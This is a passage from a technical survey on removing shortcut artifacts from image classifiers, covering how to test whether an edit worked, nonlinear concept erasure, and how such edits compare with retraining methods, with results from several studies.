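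Linhardt and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA photographs and edited it with PCA-EGEM, using 200 correctly classified photographs per class. In each, at least 75% of the relevance fell on the area where hair normally appears. The original model treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and the edit weakened this effect. Recall, the share of blond people that the model finds, rose substantially for men and for people with neckties or goatees, while overall recall hardly changed.

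Recall fell in photographs that were blurry or showed people wearing hats. The hair is hard to see in these pictures, so the model had probably relied on correlated features such as lipstick. The lower recall is a problem for a user who wants to find every blond person, but it may be acceptable to one who wants decisions based on hair.

An artifact already present in the user's data tends to survive pruning. About 1.5% of the nevi in the ISIC training data had patches, so a random sample of 700 nevi would contain about ten. Linhardt and colleagues removed these images by hand because they knew what to look for. A real user would have to notice the patches, and the second row of the table suggests that even a few patched images could preserve part of the shortcut.

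Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a model's reliance on size or colour and can't highlight a missing feature. They describe images of rat ovarian follicles, where the correct class depends on layers of cells but growing follicles are usually larger. A heatmap that highlights the follicle would look right even if the model used only its size. Size varies widely across the images, so PCA-EGEM would probably preserve this shortcut.

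Linhardt and colleagues suggest running the original model alongside the edited one after deployment and monitoring where they disagree. Those cases could reveal what the edit has pruned, which may be an artifact or valid evidence.

### Removing suspicious patches in vision transformers

Some users do have images with the artifact but don't know which ones, or what it is. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, developed a method for this case. It needs class labels but no artifact labels, and has four steps:

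1. Split the validation images into two clusters according to their average patch vectors in the last layer.
2. Take the 20 most typical images from each cluster and find the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster.
3. Decide which cluster represents a shortcut.
4. In each new image, find patches that resemble the shortcut patches and run the transformer without them.

In step 3, a person can read descriptions of the patches written by language models. In a user study, 50 people identified the artifact from such descriptions 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for guessing. The experiments used an automatic score instead. A cluster scores higher if most of its images belong to one class and the model confidently classifies images of that class correctly and images of other classes incorrectly.

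The researchers tested a ViT-B/16 on skin lesions with bandages, knee X-rays with letter markers, and ImageNet cartons with Chinese watermarks. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives the share of clean images that lost at least one patch, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Unedited | Patches removed | Last layer also retrained | Clean images affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
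| ISIC | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet cartons | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 8.5 |

Removing patches without retraining also raised average accuracy over the groups on all three datasets, by one to four points. It worked best on the knee X-rays, where the inserted markers were easy to recognise. On the other two, more than half of the reported improvement in the worst group came from retraining the last layer.

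The method may work poorly when the data contains several artifacts. On CelebA, Kuhn and colleagues found many shortcuts, including shirt collars, and removing one led the model to rely on another. Removing visible patches also can't correct a change in brightness or colour across the whole image.

Erasing a correctly identified artifact also tends to lower accuracy on images where the artifact agrees with the label. In tests by Wang and Lu, erasing the background from Waterbirds images raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% on images whose background matched the bird.

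Once someone recognises the artifact, labelling a few images may be worth the effort. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled images of benign lesions, half of them with bandages, to choose which sparse features to silence. Silencing them raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 33.5% to 74.3% without retraining the classifier.

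A user who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning may not need any images to find candidate directions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the largest directions of change in the weights reveal the spurious feature. The guarantee does not apply if the feature and the task are naturally correlated, and a person still has to inspect each direction and decide whether it represents an artifact.

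## Testing what artifact information remains

After an edit, a developer can test for remaining artifact information in two ways, which can give opposite results. The artifact is still decodable if a new classifier can detect it from the edited activations, and the model still uses it if adding it to an image changes the prediction.

Suppose an artifact raises unit 1 by 3, but the model head gives that unit a weight of zero. A classifier trained on the activations can then detect the artifact perfectly, even though the model's predictions don't depend on it. An artifact can also change predictions when the edited activations contain no information about it, if it reaches the output along a path that bypasses the edited layer.

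*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in vision transformers that count objects. The researchers copied activations from one image into another (activation patching) and trained linear classifiers (probes) to read the count from the activations. In the middle layers, copying the activations of image patches that contained objects changed the predicted count, although probes could not read the exact count from them. Copying the class token's activations affected the prediction only in the final layers, although probes could read the count from them much earlier.

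*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes similar cases in models that handle both images and text. In certain layers of one part of the BAGEL model, probes found a direction, but changing the activations along it had no effect.

### How to run the two tests

To test decodability, developers should train new probes on the edited activations and measure their accuracy on held-out images. The classifier that supplied the CAV can't be used for this test because the edit removed the direction it relies on. At least one probe should be nonlinear, such as a small neural network or an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries.

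The probes should also be run on one class at a time. In the chest X-ray data described earlier, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A probe that used only the diagnosis, predicting a tube for every collapsed lung, would reach a balanced accuracy of about 88% even if the edit had removed every trace of the tube.

To test use, developers can add the artifact to clean images $x_i$ to get $x_i^+$, then compare how much the logit changes in the edited model $f'$ and the original model $f$:

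$$R=\frac{\sum_i\lvert f'(x_i^+)-f'(x_i)\rvert}{\sum_i\lvert f(x_i^+)-f(x_i)\rvert}.$$

A value of 0 means the artifact no longer has any effect, and 1 means its effect is as large as before. In the earlier example with the tilted CAV, adding the artifact raised the original logit by 2.4 and lowered the edited one by 0.576, so $R$ is 0.24. The change of sign shows that the edit overcorrected. The formula uses absolute values because an artifact that raises some logits and lowers others could otherwise appear to have no effect.

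The test has to add the artifact to the image itself because, as shown earlier, projection cancels any CAV added to the activations. A pasted object can also change predictions by hiding what is behind it, so the test needs a control. Wang and Lu used sham edits for this. For example, they replaced one land background with another using the same editing procedure. For a band-aid, the control could be a skin-coloured patch of the same size.

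Heatmaps can't replace this test, because artifact relevance can fall while the predictions stay the same, as with the FunnyBirds backdoor in VGG16.

### Using erasure itself as a test

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a language model uses a property by erasing the property from its activations and measuring how much its predictions change. Erasing information about grammatical dependencies lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87.0 points, while erasing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it by 10.8. Linear probes could easily read properties that the later layers apparently did not use.

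The drop alone isn't enough evidence, because removing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four checks:

1. The activations contain the property.
2. Removing the property makes the predictions worse.
3. Removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
4. Adding the property back brings performance close to its original level.

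Comparing predictions before and after erasure can help show whether the original model relied on an artifact, but it can't validate the edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this method assumes the erasure removes the artifact precisely. If predictions stay the same, the model may not use the artifact, or the erasure may have missed it. Adding the artifact to the input avoids this problem because the test doesn't depend on the eraser.

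### An artifact that doesn't change the average

Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on every clean input, −2 on half of the artifact inputs and +2 on the other half. This could happen if a grey ruler made dark skin look brighter and pale skin look darker. The mean is zero with and without the artifact, so the pattern-CAV is the zero vector and there is no direction to project out. LEACE also leaves the activations unchanged, because its guarantee covers only linear classifiers and already holds.

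The rule "absolute value above 1" nevertheless identifies every artifact input. An ordinary neural network can compute this rule, since

$$\lvert a\rvert=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a).$$

Two units in the next layer are therefore enough to turn the artifact into a signal that a linear head can use. Even without them, a linear head that gives the unit a weight of 0.8 shifts individual logits up or down by 1.6, which can change predictions even though the average logit stays the same.

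A projection can create this pattern. Suppose blue band-aids shift the activation by $(2,0)$ and yellow ones by $(0,2)$, both colours are equally common, and clean inputs are at $(0,0)$. The pattern-CAV points along $(1,1)$. Projecting it out moves the blue band-aids to $(1,-1)$ and the yellow ones to $(-1,1)$. Their average now matches the clean inputs, but unit 1 minus unit 2 is 2 for blue, −2 for yellow and 0 for clean images. Projecting out a second direction, $(1,-1)$, would remove the remaining artifact information, but it would also erase everything else in those two units.

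### Gender in word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed early on that removing a direction can leave most of a concept behind. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Other researchers had already removed a gender direction from the vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition, so "nurse" was no closer to female words than to male ones.

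They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, half male-biased and half female-biased, then trained an RBF-kernel SVM on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. After the edit, the SVM identified the original bias with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after the edit, compared with 99.9% before.

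The bias survived because the edit hardly changed the distances between words. "Nurse" was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its gender association could still be inferred from its neighbours, though no longer from its own gender component. A second method, which trained new word vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then dropped that coordinate, left even more bias that the SVM could detect. The SVM's accuracy fell from 98.65% to 96.53%.

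Much of the remaining information was probably linear, although this result is often treated as evidence of nonlinear recovery. Standard two-way clustering divides the space with a flat boundary, so the 92.5% match means that a linear classifier could have done about as well. The edit removed a gender direction computed from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", which missed other differences between male-biased and female-biased words. Projecting out the difference between the means of those two groups would have removed more. The experiment also used only the most extreme words, and it tested whether gender was decodable, not whether another model would use it.

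### Erasing nonlinear information

One approach to nonlinear erasure computes extra features, such as squares, and applies a linear eraser to them. In the example with −2 and +2, the square is 4 with the artifact and 0 without it, so a linear eraser could find the difference. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features.

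For example, suppose artifact inputs are split equally between −1 and +1, while half of the clean inputs are at 0 and the rest are split equally between $-\sqrt2$ and $+\sqrt2$. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so an eraser that uses only the values and their squares changes nothing. The rule "absolute value between 0.5 and 1.2" still identifies every artifact input and no clean ones.

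Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, instead trains a network to reduce a general measure of dependence between activations and concept labels:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac1{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between every pair of activations, $L$ contains the similarity between their labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With a suitable similarity measure and unlimited data, the value is zero only if activations and labels are independent, in which case no classifier could detect the concept from the activations.

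One study tested erasure methods on language-model activations by training several nonlinear probes after each edit and reporting the accuracy of the best one. The best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance on three tasks, while Obliviator reduced it to about chance. Obliviator can also greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. On short biographies represented by BERT, a profession classifier was about 56% accurate after erasure, or 61% if Obliviator could use profession labels. Holstege and colleagues measured about 81% with unedited activations in their experiment.

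Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept about 74% at a similar level of erasure. They train an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept label separately, so the compressed activation doesn't need to contain the concept. A penalty on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, trains the encoder to remove it. They prove that erasure is complete and nothing else is lost if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed activation is independent of the concept. Training on finite data doesn't ensure either condition. In a comparison on LLaMA activations, probes still identified gender with about 63% accuracy.

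The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all other information in the activations, which is rarely true of a shortcut. Suppose half of a set of chest X-rays showed a tube, and each half had the same rate of collapsed lungs as the matching group in the data above. If the activations were fully independent of the tube, any classifier using them would diagnose a collapsed lung equally often in both halves, so it would misclassify at least 38.5% of the images. As with linear erasure, a better target is to make the activations independent of the tube within each diagnosis. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced accuracy more when the two labels were more strongly correlated in the data used to fit it.

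When a model's original head is kept, the main practical problem is that the head can't use the compressed activations. Simai and colleagues avoid this by decoding them again with the desired concept value and applying the resulting change to the original activation. In a language model, this reduced the toxicity of the output from 0.163 to 0.074 without retraining the final layer. Adding a fixed vector to the activations reduced it almost as much, to 0.076, but the text was somewhat less fluent. Nonlinear erasure may therefore have only a small advantage when the head is fixed, and the method still needs testing on image artifacts.

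*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) takes a more cautious approach by learning a projection instead of a flexible nonlinear function, which could damage unrelated information.

### When the prediction still depends on an undetectable cue

Wang and Lu compared decodability and use directly in image classifiers. Their tests covered Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the background and an object next to the car are both shortcuts. After each edit, they trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer to detect the cue. They also measured the cue residual,

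$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{edited}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})}{\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})},$$

where JS measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The original and edited predictions are for the image with the cue, and the cue-free prediction is the unedited model's output after the researchers removed the cue from the image. The table gives averages over both datasets and two architectures.

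| Edit | Probe accuracy (%) | Cue residual | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 1.00 | 61.8 |
| Zeroing the cue's positions | 75.8 | 0.47 | 78.8 |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9 | 0.28 | 82.6 |
| LEACE at all positions | 50.4 | 0.27 | 82.1 |
| Copying activations from the cue-free image | 55.2 | 0.19 | 84.2 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7 | 0.16 | 85.6 |

After LEACE, the probe performed at chance, but the classifier's predictions were still further from the cue-free ones than after the last two edits, which left the cue slightly more decodable. The edit with the lowest probe accuracy was therefore not the best one.

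The residual of 0.27 could reflect the cue's remaining influence, damage that LEACE did to other features, or both, because the comparison is with the unedited model. Running the edited model on the cue-free image as well would separate the two effects. Any remaining influence from the cue may be partly nonlinear, which the probe could not detect.

### Other positions in the image

The probe could often identify the cue even after zeroing, because the cue had already influenced activations elsewhere in the image. Wang and Lu tracked this spread by measuring how much of the change in activations lay within the cue's own region at each layer. In 80% to 89% of cases, the change spread beyond that region before local replacement stopped working. Replacement typically stopped working permanently between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. Local correction with their reset module was also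 less effective late in the network. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, correcting every image left a cue residual of 0.30 when applied halfway through the network and 0.60 when applied near the end.

Missing part of the cue is worse than covering too much. On Waterbirds, Evidence Reset left a residual of 0.15 with an accurate mask, 0.26 when the mask was expanded by 40%, and 0.61 when holes were cut in 40% of it. An edit that applies to every position doesn't need a mask, but applying LEACE everywhere hardly lowered the residual in the table, which suggests that this isn't always a solution.

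### Copies, bypasses and compensation

Suppose two units both rise to 3 when the artifact is present, and the next layer uses the larger of the two values. Removing the artifact's effect requires silencing both units. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

A skip connection can carry the artifact past an edit. If a ResNet block receives an artifact signal of 3 and its convolutions add another 1, an edit inside the block removes at most the added 1, and the skip connection carries the original 3 forward unchanged. A probe inside the block could miss this remaining signal, but a probe after the two paths rejoin would find it.

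Later layers can compensate for the edit even though their weights stay fixed. Suppose unit $a$ carries an artifact signal of 3, a skip connection carries the same signal as $s$, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-a)$. The head adds this unit's output to $a$. The sum is $3+0$ before the edit and $0+3$ after the edit sets $a$ to zero, so the logit doesn't change.

Normalisation can have a milder form of this effect. If a layer scales its input to length 1, the activation $(4,3)$ becomes $(0.8,0.6)$. Zeroing unit 1 first gives $(0,1)$, which strengthens any trace of the artifact in unit 2. It is unclear how often these effects undo an artifact edit in practice, but measuring predictions after the edit accounts for all of them.

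### Shortcuts spread over several layers

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) tested whether a shortcut can be traced to one part of a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four architectures into six blocks each and compared networks trained on clean images with networks trained on images containing an artifact. They then trained networks in which one block learned from clean images while the others learned from images with the artifact, and measured how much of the extra error caused by the shortcut disappeared.

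In one experiment, a handwritten digit that indicated the class was blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. This raised a ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Training only the fifth block on clean images removed 66% of the extra error, and training only the fourth removed 46%. Training a single block did not remove all of it in any architecture. The contributions of the ResNet's six blocks add up to 144%, so they overlap.

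In the reverse experiment, one block learned from biased images and the rest from clean ones. This produced at most 10% of the extra error, apparently because the other blocks learned to work around the biased one.

These findings don't rule out editing a single layer, because the blocks adapted to one another during training, whereas an edit leaves the weights unchanged. In a network without skip connections, all information passes through every layer, so an accurate edit at one layer could block the whole shortcut. But the best layer to edit probably depends on the artifact. Early and middle blocks contributed most to encoding the digit, while a shortcut between gender and hair colour in CelebA arose mainly in later blocks.

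Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that biased training makes networks neglect valid features, and that the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of this effect in their main experiments. A model can therefore remain inaccurate even after an edit removes the artifact completely, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that some of the artifact remains.

### When another shortcut takes over

In Kuhn and colleagues' work on CelebA, removing one shortcut led the model to rely on another. The same problem occurs in UrbanCars, though more mildly. When Wang and Lu corrected only the background, the background's residual fell from 1.00 to 0.16, while the residual for the object next to the car rose slightly to 1.05. The residual of the uncorrected cue rose by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of cases.

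Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 68.1%, and then correcting the object raised it to 80.1%. Testing only for the background artifact would have missed the remaining problem with the object.

### A sequence of checks

If the head stays fixed, the tests on images (steps 4 to 6 below) determine whether the edit works, and the probes help explain a failure. Decodable artifact information matters more if someone later trains a new head, because that head could learn to use the artifact again. All steps need images that were not used to fit the edit.

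| Check | What a failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train new linear probes on the edited layer, within each class | Lower loss than a constant guess | An inaccurate CAV, or too few directions |
| 2. Train nonlinear probes on the same activations | Only the nonlinear probes beat guessing | The artifact shifts different images in different directions |
| 3. Train probes on later layers, especially where skip connections rejoin | Guessing at the edited layer, but better than guessing later | A bypass around the edit |
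| 4. Add the artifact to clean images of every class, varying its position and appearance | Predictions change more than after a sham edit | The model still uses the artifact, or the edit overcorrected if the change has the opposite sign |
| 5. Paint out natural artifacts | Predictions change, although pasted artifacts have no effect | The edit fits only the pasted version |
| 6. Repeat step 4 with other known artifacts | Another artifact has more influence than before the edit | The model relies more on a remaining shortcut |

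## Deciding between an edit and retraining

If an edited model fails these tests, the developer can look for a better edit or change the model's weights by training. Few experiments compare the two options directly. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that correction methods are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about the artifact and the available data. Delzer and Bender made the most detailed comparison, testing P-ClArC against four methods that train the model further.

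### The four training methods

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, retrains only the last layer, using the same number of images from every combination of class and artifact.
- Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- RR-ClArC, by Dreyer and colleagues, fine-tunes the layers after the CAV and penalises sensitivity to it.
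- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), by Bender and colleagues, alters each image until the prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

RR-ClArC starts from the same direction $v$ as P-ClArC but minimises

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(v^\top\nabla_a\tilde f(a)\big)^2,$$

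where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. For the earlier linear head with weights $(0.8, 1)$ and $v=(1,0)$, the penalty is $0.8^2=0.64$. Training shrinks the first weight and can raise the second to make up for it, which projection can't do.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC come from overlapping teams at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and TU Berlin. Bender is the lead developer of CFKD, so the comparison isn't an independent test of that method.

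### Results with correct artifact labels

Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset. Four of the datasets had 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the artifact appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, which left two groups with eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only one group had eight training images. The fifth dataset had 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles, with their natural correlation between size and class.

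The table gives accuracy in per cent, first averaged over the four groups and then for the worst group. The last column uses artifact labels found by clustering heatmaps, which the next subsection explains.

| Dataset (artifact) | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, correct labels | P-ClArC, clustered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 76.1 / 39.7 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 |
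| Smiling faces (watermark opacity), symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 64.6 / 34.6 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | — |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | — |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | — |
| Breast cancer tissue (hospital's colour cast), symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | — |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.5 / 32.2 |
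| Follicles (size) | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 78.3 / 66.7 |

With correct labels, P-ClArC and Group DRO were the only methods that raised the average on all nine datasets. But P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy stayed below 50% on four of them, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. It helped least with gender, probably because a network recognises gender from many features that don't lie along a single direction.

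Here are the methods' mean scores over the nine datasets, with correct labels for those that need them:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 | — |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | A few epochs |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | Often several hundred epochs, at most two hours |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | At most 25 epochs, usually one to two minutes |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | Over 200 epochs in some cases |
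| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | The most expensive; also trains an image generator |

In this study, Delzer and Bender inserted the P-ClArC projection, then fine-tuned the later layers and kept the version with the best validation score. The results don't separate the effect of the projection from that of the fine-tuning, so the projection alone, with the weights fixed, could do worse.

The datasets were also hard for P-ClArC because brightness, opacity and size vary continuously, unlike a band-aid, which is either present or absent. In the medical experiments by Pahde and colleagues, where the artifact was a distinct object or a fixed change, P-ClArC often recovered 20 to 35 points on poisoned images without this fine-tuning.

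CFKD's lead comes partly from its teacher, a network trained on the same task with balanced data. A developer who had such a network could deploy it instead. A human teacher would have to judge four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 pairs for a dataset of 1,000 images. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher successfully, but only on Squares.

Their 2025 paper also compares P-ClArC with CFKD, but includes no pruning method. Its five P-ClArC scores are the same as those in the first, third, fifth, seventh and last rows of the dataset table, so they don't independently confirm those results. DFR's scores differ between the two papers by 9.4 points on the follicles and 8.7 on the symmetric tissue images, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

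CFKD also depends on a good method for altering the images. It raised average accuracy on the tissue images from 55.3% to 78.7% with the method its developers built, but accuracy stayed the same or fell with three older methods.

### Finding the labels

All of these methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the artifact. Group DRO needs these labels for every training and validation image, and DFR needs them for a balanced subset. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can estimate the CAV from labelled images of one class, but choosing among versions of the edit still requires labelled validation images from every group.

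Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, can suggest labels. It groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that the classifier reaches its prediction differently in each group. A person then decides in which groups the classifier relies on the artifact.

Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they plotted the heatmaps as points and outlined the clusters by hand. Even then, only 20% of the images assigned to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there. The clusters reflected background colour instead of gender on the blond-hair data, and on some tissue images they reflected a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

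On the five datasets with usable labels, P-ClArC's average accuracy was about three points lower with clustered labels than with correct ones. On the asymmetric tissue images, the clustered labels raised average accuracy by one point but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%. RR-ClArC was more sensitive to label quality. On the follicles, its accuracy fell from 79.8% with correct labels to 68.8% with clustered ones, below that of the uncorrected network.

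Delzer and Bender consider manual labelling infeasible for large datasets, but labelling a thousand images for a visible watermark would probably take less time than tuning SpRAy. P-ClArC needs even less manual labelling if the developer can paste the artifact into images, because each pair of images is then already labelled.

### Choosing a version with two validation images

P-ClArC's loss on asymmetric Squares is more likely due to the small validation set than to wrong labels. Its average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.2%, even though at least 98% of the clustered labels in each group were correct. The smallest group had only two validation images, so each one changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over groups by 12.5.

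For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender searched over 13 layers, two classes, two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarising activations, or up to 156 combinations. Suppose an edited version of the network classifies only 30% of the smallest group correctly. It has a 9% chance of getting both of that group's validation images right. Among 20 independent versions this poor, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. Versions of the same network aren't independent, but the search can still select one that scored well by chance.

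For asymmetric blond hair, the validation score was highest with the projection at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. For the follicles, the search selected an SVM direction that scored 76.6% on the test set. A pattern-CAV with otherwise the same settings would have scored 81.1%.

The search also reduces P-ClArC's advantage in computing time, because 156 versions at one to two minutes each take about three to five hours. RR-ClArC requires the same choices, plus a penalty strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Small changes in RR-ClArC's settings often had large effects.

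If the artifact is a watermark or a band-aid, the developer can avoid most of this problem by pasting it into validation images of every class. The measured accuracy for a group of 100 images has a standard error of at most five percentage points, compared with up to 35 for a group of two. Gender and follicle size are much harder to insert into existing images, so they usually require new ones.

### What retraining can add

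DFR did poorly in this study largely because it had little to learn from. Its balanced set usually contained 32 images, all taken from the training data, and most of the networks already classified them almost perfectly. The loss was close to zero, so the last layer hardly changed. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images and raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, six points more than P-ClArC.

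*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports much larger gains with larger datasets and a pretrained ResNet-50. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 86.9% on UrbanCars. The ranking by Delzer and Bender therefore applies mainly to small datasets and networks trained from scratch.

Alavi also tested whether retraining only the last layer is enough. The method randomly changes the artifacts in the training images so that they no longer predict the class, then trains on the changed images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

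| Network and task | Before | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-50, birds with two artifacts | 66.5 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch, cats and dogs with four artifacts | 0.0 | 19.0 | 71.3 |

The second network had apparently learned too little about cats and dogs for a new last layer to use. An edit just before a linear last layer would have the same problem, because the edit and the layer combine into another linear last layer, which can't beat the best one that training could find. A developer can therefore retrain the last layer on a few hundred balanced images as a quick test. If worst-group accuracy on separate images is still poor, an edit just before that layer probably won't help, and the whole network needs retraining.

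Retraining on cleaned data can work very well when the artifact is easy to separate. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) added one of three watermarks to every handwritten 6 in a training set. They split each image into a sum of small learned strokes, deleted the strokes that overlapped most with the watermark, and trained new networks on the result. On test digits with watermarks spread evenly over the classes, these networks came within 0.7 points of networks trained on clean data. That figure is for the best number of deleted strokes, and the researchers knew exactly where the watermark was. Still, cleaned data also protects any model trained on it later, whereas an edit repairs only one model.

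Edits make the most sense when the training data is unavailable. A hospital that has only a downloaded classifier can't retrain it with Group DRO, but it can estimate a CAV from a few dozen images. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images isn't a good substitute, because it barely reduced the artifact's effect in the skin-lesion test by Linhardt and colleagues.

### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

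Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, warn that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They built the UrbanCars dataset to test this. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car each match the class in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25%. Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is mismatched, when only the object is, and when both are.

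Alavi tested Just Train Twice on the same dataset. This method trains a second time with extra weight on images the first model got wrong. It closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

Li and colleagues also placed a faint watermark over every ImageNet validation image. An ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons, which often have watermarks in the training data, rose by 40 points. A network trained on images with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons but lost only 17.3 points overall, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. It therefore relied more on the watermark than the ordinary network did if judged by accuracy on cartons, but less if judged by overall accuracy.

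All the correction methods that Li and colleagues tested change the network's weights. On UrbanCars, they trained the whole network for every method except DFR, and on ImageNet they trained only the last layer. As in the earlier example from Khani and Liang, training can raise the weight on the remaining shortcut. An edit that keeps the weights fixed can't raise it, but can still lower accuracy for some groups.

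Suppose a linear head gives the car a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. If a feature points to the true class, it adds its weight to the score for that class. Otherwise, it subtracts its weight. The prediction is correct if the score is positive.

| Misleading features | Before the edit | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
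| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The edit completely removes the background's influence on the prediction and leaves the object's weight at 2.5. But the model now fails whenever the object points to the wrong class, because the background no longer outweighs it. Average accuracy over the four groups drops from 75% to 50%.

Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support and proves when it occurs in a linear model. Removing a shortcut that points to the right answer makes a correct prediction wrong if the original score is positive but no larger than that shortcut's weight. Worst-group accuracy never falls in this model, and here the lowest score rises from −3.5 to −0.5. In the logistic version with unlimited data, retraining leaves the remaining features' weights unchanged, so it gives the same classifier as a perfect edit.

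Alavi found the predicted pattern in bird photographs with two artifacts, the background and a watermark. Retraining with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both artifacts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. These networks were retrained, so the results don't isolate the effect of an edit.

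The UrbanCars experiment by Wang and Lu is a closer comparison because their classifier stayed fixed, and correcting only the background barely increased the object's influence. The Whac-A-Mole problem therefore applies to edits, but mainly because the classifier loses the support that the removed shortcut gave to correct predictions, not because the second shortcut becomes much stronger. Developers should correct all known artifacts together and report accuracy for every combination of them.

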